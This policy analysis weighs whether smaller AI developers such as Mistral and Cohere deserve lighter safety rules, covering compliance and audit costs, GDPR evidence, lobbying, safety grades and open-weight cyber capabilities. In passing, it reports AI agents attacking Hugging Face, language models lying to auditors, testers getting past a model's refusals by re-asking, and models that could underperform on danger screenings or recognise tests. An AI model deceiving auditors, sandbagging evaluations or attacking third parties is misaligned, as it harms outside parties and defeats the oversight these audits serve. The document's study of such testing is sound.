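In Europe that autumn, the argument was more about whether to compete at the frontier at all than about pace. Arthur Mensch of Mistral made his case in Le Monde in October. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports that he was answering "serious people" who would let the United States and China pay for frontier models while Europe built applications on them, as it had with the internet. They thought open models made by others would be enough for the rest.

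Mensch called this a fundamental error. He argued that the internet ran on open protocols that nobody owned, whereas a closed model belongs to a company that can raise its price, withdraw a version or cut off access without notice. The model also determines what the applications built on it can do. He cited the loss of Anthropic's models in June, when Europeans had no part in the decision to restore access. He warned that if Europe did nothing, it would get only "second tier export versions" and pay trillions of euros for the licences.

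Mensch's argument is convincing about closed models, but less so about the open ones his opponents had in mind. Nobody can switch off a model that a European company has already downloaded. Good open models are also available. Hot Air cites an index that puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in November, 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The danger is that the supplier stops publishing new versions, leaving a company that has only built applications unable to replace them. Mensch also has a commercial interest, because a free Chinese model competes directly with Mistral's own.

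The other difficulty is money. Research for CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American technology companies, put the cost of sovereign AI for the EU at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA's members would lose sales if Europe built its own systems, so the higher figure needs some caution. Yet even €115 billion, spread over ten years, is only about a tenth of what OpenAI plans to spend on computing infrastructure each year. ITPro also quotes Forrester analyst Dario Maisto, warning that a skills shortage can slow the rollout of sovereign systems.

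A German plan to help create at least three leading European labs fits Mensch's position, and it would also spread the money among them. If the EU spent all €18 billion on three labs, each would get €6 billion, twice what Mistral raised in September and about what OpenAI would spend in three weeks under its plan. One well-funded lab might get closer to the frontier, but Europe would then depend on a single supplier, and Mensch warns about concentration.

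Other governments have already committed money to reducing their dependence on foreign AI. Canada announced its C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere at the end of October, and Britain has set up a £500 million fund for sovereign AI start-ups. Neither measure required a change to safety rules, and the EU has left its obligations for general-purpose models unchanged.

### Which demands governments have met

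| Demand | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public money, computing power or contracts | Cohere, Mistral, Korean start-ups | Largely met, by Canada, Korea and others |
| A two-year pause in the AI Act | Mistral and European industry | Partly met: 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems, nothing for models |
| Rules for uses of AI instead of models | Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Refused in the EU; India's guidelines take this approach |
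| Duties in proportion to a company's size | Cohere, Korean start-ups | Some relief in the EU; in the US Congress, only proposals |
| Wide participation in writing standards | Cohere | Met in part in the EU, where Cohere and Mistral sit on the code's taskforce; no foreign developer signed the White House accord |
| No relaxed competition rules for the leaders | Cohere | The accord contains no waiver, but lets the signatories set standards together |
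| Protection against a sudden loss of access | Cohere, Mistral | Unanswered: Washington keeps its export powers |

Governments have most readily provided help that didn't depend on other governments. Canada can buy shares in Cohere, for example, but it can't give Cohere a seat at a meeting in Washington or limit American export controls.

International coordination has so far advanced mainly between the two strongest countries. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and two governments can arrange it faster than 80 could. But it gives no role to Canada or France, and their developers' next obvious chance to argue for a role is the AI summit in Switzerland in 2027.

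## What the evidence shows about costs, influence and safety practice

Cohere and Mistral say that safety rules burden smaller developers more than larger ones and that the largest developers shape those rules. They also say they accept the need for safety. Researchers have gathered evidence on all three claims, but their work has seldom focused on these two companies.

### What compliance costs

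The most detailed cost estimate for general models comes from a think tank that wanted stricter rules for them. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the duties in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the toughest version under negotiation that December. For each model, it assumed five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, a second outside evaluation because the model fails the first, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It also assumed that internal testing takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in training computation. Its components add up to these totals per model:

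| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Smaller developers are right that they pay relatively more for compliance. The largest model in the table requires 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its compliance cost is only about 70% higher, so compliance takes a share of investment 19 times as high for the smallest model. That share is still only 1.34%, which is unlikely to determine whether a company trains a model.

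The shares are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of chips the developer can reuse for its next model. If a developer rented its computers and spent €30 million on a run of 10^25 FLOP, the same €0.98 million would be about 3%. The estimate also predates the EU code of practice, which added duties such as fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code gives no cost and says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

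Mistral has a five-person compliance team. At an assumed €150,000 each, the team would cost €750,000 a year, or about 0.2% of the company's annualised sales in February. This rough estimate leaves out the engineers who test the models, but the total would have to be many times larger to threaten the company.

Critics of the Act often cite higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects earlier estimates of up to €400,000 per system and up to 17% of development costs. However, €400,000 is 17% of about €2.4 million, far less than it costs to train a model above the EU's threshold. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost roughly $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that. For a start-up that sells a hiring tool and earns $2 million a year, the initial cost would be 30% of revenue. The fixed-cost argument is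 therefore stronger for small firms that build products on other companies' models than for Mistral or Cohere.

### What tests and audits cost

Running a standard test is cheap for a developer. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and that a version with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left one model out of a web-browsing test because running it would have cost about $20,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that such prices are becoming prohibitive for academic groups. These prices matter little to a company that spends tens of millions on training, but they reduce the number of outsiders who can check its claims without its funding.

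Specialists' time costs more, and the amount depends on how thorough the audit is. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. At the highest salary in The Future Society's estimate, that is about €35,000 of work. The investigation was narrow. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic's contract with Accenture, at $200 million a year, is several thousand times as expensive. A rule that requires "an independent audit" without specifying how thorough it must be could therefore cost a smaller developer almost nothing or more than it earns.

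The details of the July investigation come from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers also measured what auditors need by training small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large the auditing network was. More questions and a larger network helped more than access to the inner workings when measuring unequal treatment of two groups. That access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. For detecting lies by four language models, including one of Mistral's, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit.

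These resources can partly replace one another, which may help open-weight developers. Anyone auditing a downloaded Mistral model already has full access to its inner workings, whereas an auditor of GPT-6 has to negotiate for that access. Goyal and colleagues give no prices, though, and two of their three tasks used small models they trained for the experiment.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

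The best measured precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law on how organisations collect and share personal data, enforced since 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies, or vendors, that websites use for advertising, video hosting and counting visitors. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 leading websites, using software to appear as a French user, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

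| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | down 15% | back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | up 17% | back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | down 24% | down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | up 25.3% | up 6.3% |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, so Google and Facebook gained market share. The rise in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused it. Johnson and colleagues think sites may prefer large vendors because they offer better products or seem legally safer.

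That explanation is more worrying for Cohere than the fixed-cost argument. A bank that fears a fine may choose OpenAI over Cohere for the same reason, even if Cohere can easily afford to comply. An exemption would not reassure the bank and might make it more nervous, an effect that France, Germany and Italy feared in 2023.

The study also found that sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. The study's suggested explanation is that the GDPR sets fines as a percentage of worldwide revenue. The AI Act does this too, so a developer with few European customers might decide that selling in Europe isn't worth the risk.

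Most of the effect had disappeared within seven months, so the often-quoted 17% describes a temporary change. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years before the law, and the researchers had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites. Websites may also have stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020. The study measured market shares, not prices.

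*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger losses among the 4.1 million apps it followed in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left because of the law, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so the losses were not limited to worthless apps. The apps that remained became less intrusive. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter the market, the researchers estimated that the law cut the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run. That estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than the app counts do, and it leaves out the value of privacy.

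A wider review of research on the law, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), also concludes that small and medium-sized firms lost ground while the largest technology companies gained share in advertising and analytics. Some of the studies it covers draw on little data. One, on small firms, relied on 13 interviews and 103 survey answers from German-speaking experts.

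These results may not apply to AI rules with a size threshold. The GDPR applies to a two-person app developer as well as to Google, and the apps that vanished mostly came from people with little money. The AI Act's strict duties start at training runs that cost tens of millions, and the Californian and New York laws apply most of their duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A threshold should prevent most of the exits that Janßen and colleagues found, since very small firms would have few or no duties.

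A threshold that exempts smaller developers can't stop customers from preferring large suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that start-ups dispute that the $500 million thresholds spare them higher compliance costs. He gives no figures, and nobody appears to have measured what exempt AI companies spend because of such laws. Asking Cohere's and Mistral's customers why they chose or rejected a supplier would help more than another estimate of paperwork.

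### What news coverage reveals about influence

Gomez's other claim is that the largest developers shape the rules for everyone. Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to document corporate influence on AI regulation. A group of seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and developed a list of 27 mechanisms by which companies influence regulation:

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
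|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who take jobs at companies they regulated |
| Market influence | 4 | A closed group of companies that sets standards |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading copyright and privacy law |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do |

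They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. Twenty-five were a random sample of articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the end of the AI Act negotiations and the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. To find these reports, they collected 24,629 Google News search results, kept only those from Reuters, filtered them by words in the title, chose 181 relevant articles and sampled from those.

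Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on. This left 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles.

The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from the forum but 3% of the Reuters reports. The forum's members were already interested in capture, while Reuters mostly covers announcements and disputes. A private meeting that changed a law without anyone noticing would not appear in either set. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, or whether any mechanism changed a rule.

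The way the study selected articles also makes it a poor comparison of large and small firms. An article's title had to contain one of 17 search terms, which included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but not Mistral, Cohere or Anthropic. An article about Mistral could still qualify if its title contained another term, such as "summit" or "regulation", but the method makes the large companies more visible. The sample included one article about Mistral's partnership with the German defence company Helsing. A reader first labelled it as economic pressure on the German government, but the team later removed the label because the article described no threat.

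Two of the market mechanisms directly concern smaller developers. One is using a consortium to set standards without other affected parties, which is close to Gomez's complaint about the largest developers. The other is organising small companies to oppose a policy. The study defines this as a known tactic but does not establish how common it is, and no market mechanism is among the ten most frequent. The articles it covers end in March 2025, a year and a half before Amodei's plan and the White House accord, so it can't show whether the first mechanism has since become more important.

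The researchers mostly recorded resistance to rules, whereas Gomez accuses Amodei of using rules to hold others back. The most common justification, found in 16% of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape followed in 15%, then appeals to the national interest, and then appeals to competitiveness in 12%. Mistral and its industrial partners used much the same arguments in May 2026. The study also counts breaking copyright law as a mechanism, although that is different from shaping the law. The study therefore supports a general concern about corporate power better than the specific claim that leading firms design safety rules to burden their rivals.

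### What companies spend on lobbying

The technology industry spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. That is over two-fifths of Mistral's annualised sales in February 2026. In Washington, the consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 170% more than three years earlier. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reports both counts and says Meta, Google and Microsoft still spend the most, while OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly built up their Washington offices. The campaign group Leading the Future raised $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates in the 2026 elections.

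Neither count is limited to lobbying on safety rules. The Brussels total covers the whole industry, including its work on advertising and competition law, and many of the American lobbyists represent companies that only use AI. AI companies also lobby for different outcomes. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter regulation, while OpenAI has worked to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. Congress had twice rejected blocking state laws by April 2026, so a large lobbying budget does not guarantee a result.

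TechCentral.ie gives no spending figure for Mistral or Cohere, but it describes a different kind of influence. Mistral presented a 22-point plan for European AI in Brussels, and the political scientist Charles Thibout pointed to the close ties between Mensch and President Macron. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times in six months of 2023, which also cost little. Smaller developers seem to be well connected in their home countries, even though they are outspent everywhere.

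### Whether smaller developers practise safety

Cohere published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments and Mistral did not. The two also differ in how much outsiders know about them. The broadest independent rating is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The scores of the top three and bottom three come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East:

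| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Mistral came last, with a score of 0.33. If all six areas of the index count equally, that is equivalent to one C and five Fs, so Mistral must have done badly on ordinary matters such as governance and information sharing. Mensch could object that the index rewards companies for planning against catastrophes he considers fictional, but that objection applies only to existential safety, which is one of the six areas.

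The grades partly measure openness. Fortune (2025) reported that the panel relies on public documents and what companies choose to tell it, and that only five of the eight companies in the previous edition answered its survey. A developer that tested carefully but published nothing would get a poor grade. eWeek notes that the scores are not a certification of how safely a model behaves in use. Still, a company that asks governments to trust it with lighter duties should expect outsiders to judge it by what it publishes.

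Company size explains little of the ranking. SpaceXAI has far more money than Mistral, and both failed. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, scored higher than SpaceXAI. A small budget doesn't explain Mistral's result either, since The Future Society estimates that testing and documenting a model at the EU threshold costs about 0.03% of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September.

Mistral may have safety documents that the public can't see. As a signatory of the EU code, it must give the AI Office a framework and a report for any model that carries systemic risk, and EY (2025) listed it among the companies likely to have such models. The AI Office could partly settle this by stating which signatories have submitted their documents, without publishing the contents.

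The index does not grade Cohere or Black Forest Labs. Cohere's framework concentrates on misuse such as cybercrime and on harmful mistakes in ordinary business use, which is consistent with Gomez's view of the risks. It covers weapons and loss of control less than the leading firms' frameworks do. The evidence for a gap between words and practice is therefore strong for Mistral, weak for Cohere and absent for Black Forest Labs.

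The largest developers do better, but a C+ is a low mark for companies that want the law to be based on their practices. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier safety promises. Goyal and colleagues note that Californian law did not require OpenAI to report July's attack on Hugging Face, because the law defines a critical incident mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

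### How far behind the followers are

An exemption for smaller companies is safe only if their models are much less dangerous. Most of the evidence on this concerns open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them:

| Source | What it measured | Gap behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
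| UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is wider on private tests, probably because developers can tune their models to public ones. A regulator should give the private results more weight. Even so, every estimate is under a year, and the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025.

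The best open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, and Mistral and Cohere probably trail by more. But a rule that exempts Mistral because it is small would also exempt any other company of its size.

In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading models. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It was also given 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and failed to use any of them to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so with 20 on average.

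Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete that attack only three months earlier. The result means that an ability Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in the spring was about to become available, less reliably, to anyone with enough computers. It does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank, because the test network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

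A later result, which Epoch AI reported in October, is closer to real use. Another open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. UK AISI had little trouble with safeguards on the open models it tested. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

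### Why size is a poor measure of danger

Computation is no better than revenue at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability and estimates how much computation went into some of the models:

| Model | Release | Training computation | Ability index | Above the EU's 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126 | Yes |
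| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 | No |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the computation. Epoch AI calls its computation figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still be above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 below it. The EU can designate a model below the threshold, but a law with only a compute or revenue test would not cover Kimi K2.5.

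The best argument for an exemption is that companies behind the leaders add little new danger. By the time a smaller company reaches a given ability, defenders have had some months to repair their systems, and criminals may already have a free Chinese model that is just as good. Strict duties on Mistral would then cost money and protect nobody. This argument is convincing for a model no more capable than those anyone can already download, and the EU code already relaxes some duties in that case. It is much less convincing for help with biological weapons, because people can't be protected from a disease as easily as software can be patched. It also fails once a small company's model overtakes the best free ones.

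### Rules that respond to danger

The alternative is to base a developer's duties on what its models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, comes close to this. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, whatever their developer's size. Given today's gaps, that would include the leading open-weight developers. But the definition is relative, so a model that can help make a weapon would no longer count once the best models were more than a year ahead, though it would be just as dangerous. A fixed test for particular abilities avoids this problem.

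Three simple rules would treat the same companies very differently:

| Who faces full testing | Small company, harmless model | Small company, dangerous model | Large company, harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies above a revenue limit | No duties | No duties | Full testing |
| Models that fail a short danger screening | Screening only | Full testing | Screening only |
| The same, with free public testing for small companies | Free screening | Free full testing | Screening at its own cost |

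The third rule sets the amount of testing by how dangerous the model is and uses the company's revenue only to decide who pays. Smaller developers could avoid the fixed cost without an exemption, and their models would still be tested.

Public testing suits this problem because most of the cost comes from building the test. Once UK AISI had built its simulated network, one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85 in computing, and one by DeepSeek V4-Pro about $1.19. Full assessments would cost more. If each cost €1 million, about The Future Society's figure for a model at the EU threshold, a government could test 20 models a year for €20 million, roughly a fiftieth of what Canada is investing in Cohere. Public testing can also be quick. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release and before the planned publication of its weights.

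Testing by ability also has weaknesses. A developer could train a model to do badly on the screening, and some models can already recognise tests. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with substituted answers suggests that testers need to examine the model's internals to detect such behaviour, which is easier with open weights. The Kimi K3 assessment was partial because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the institutes could run. Neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, whatever their tests found.

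The choice of tester also affects whether others trust the results. For example, the Canadian AI Safety Institute could screen Cohere's models at public expense, but the Canadian government would then be testing a company it partly owns. A joint test with the British institute would be more convincing to Cohere's competitors and foreign customers.
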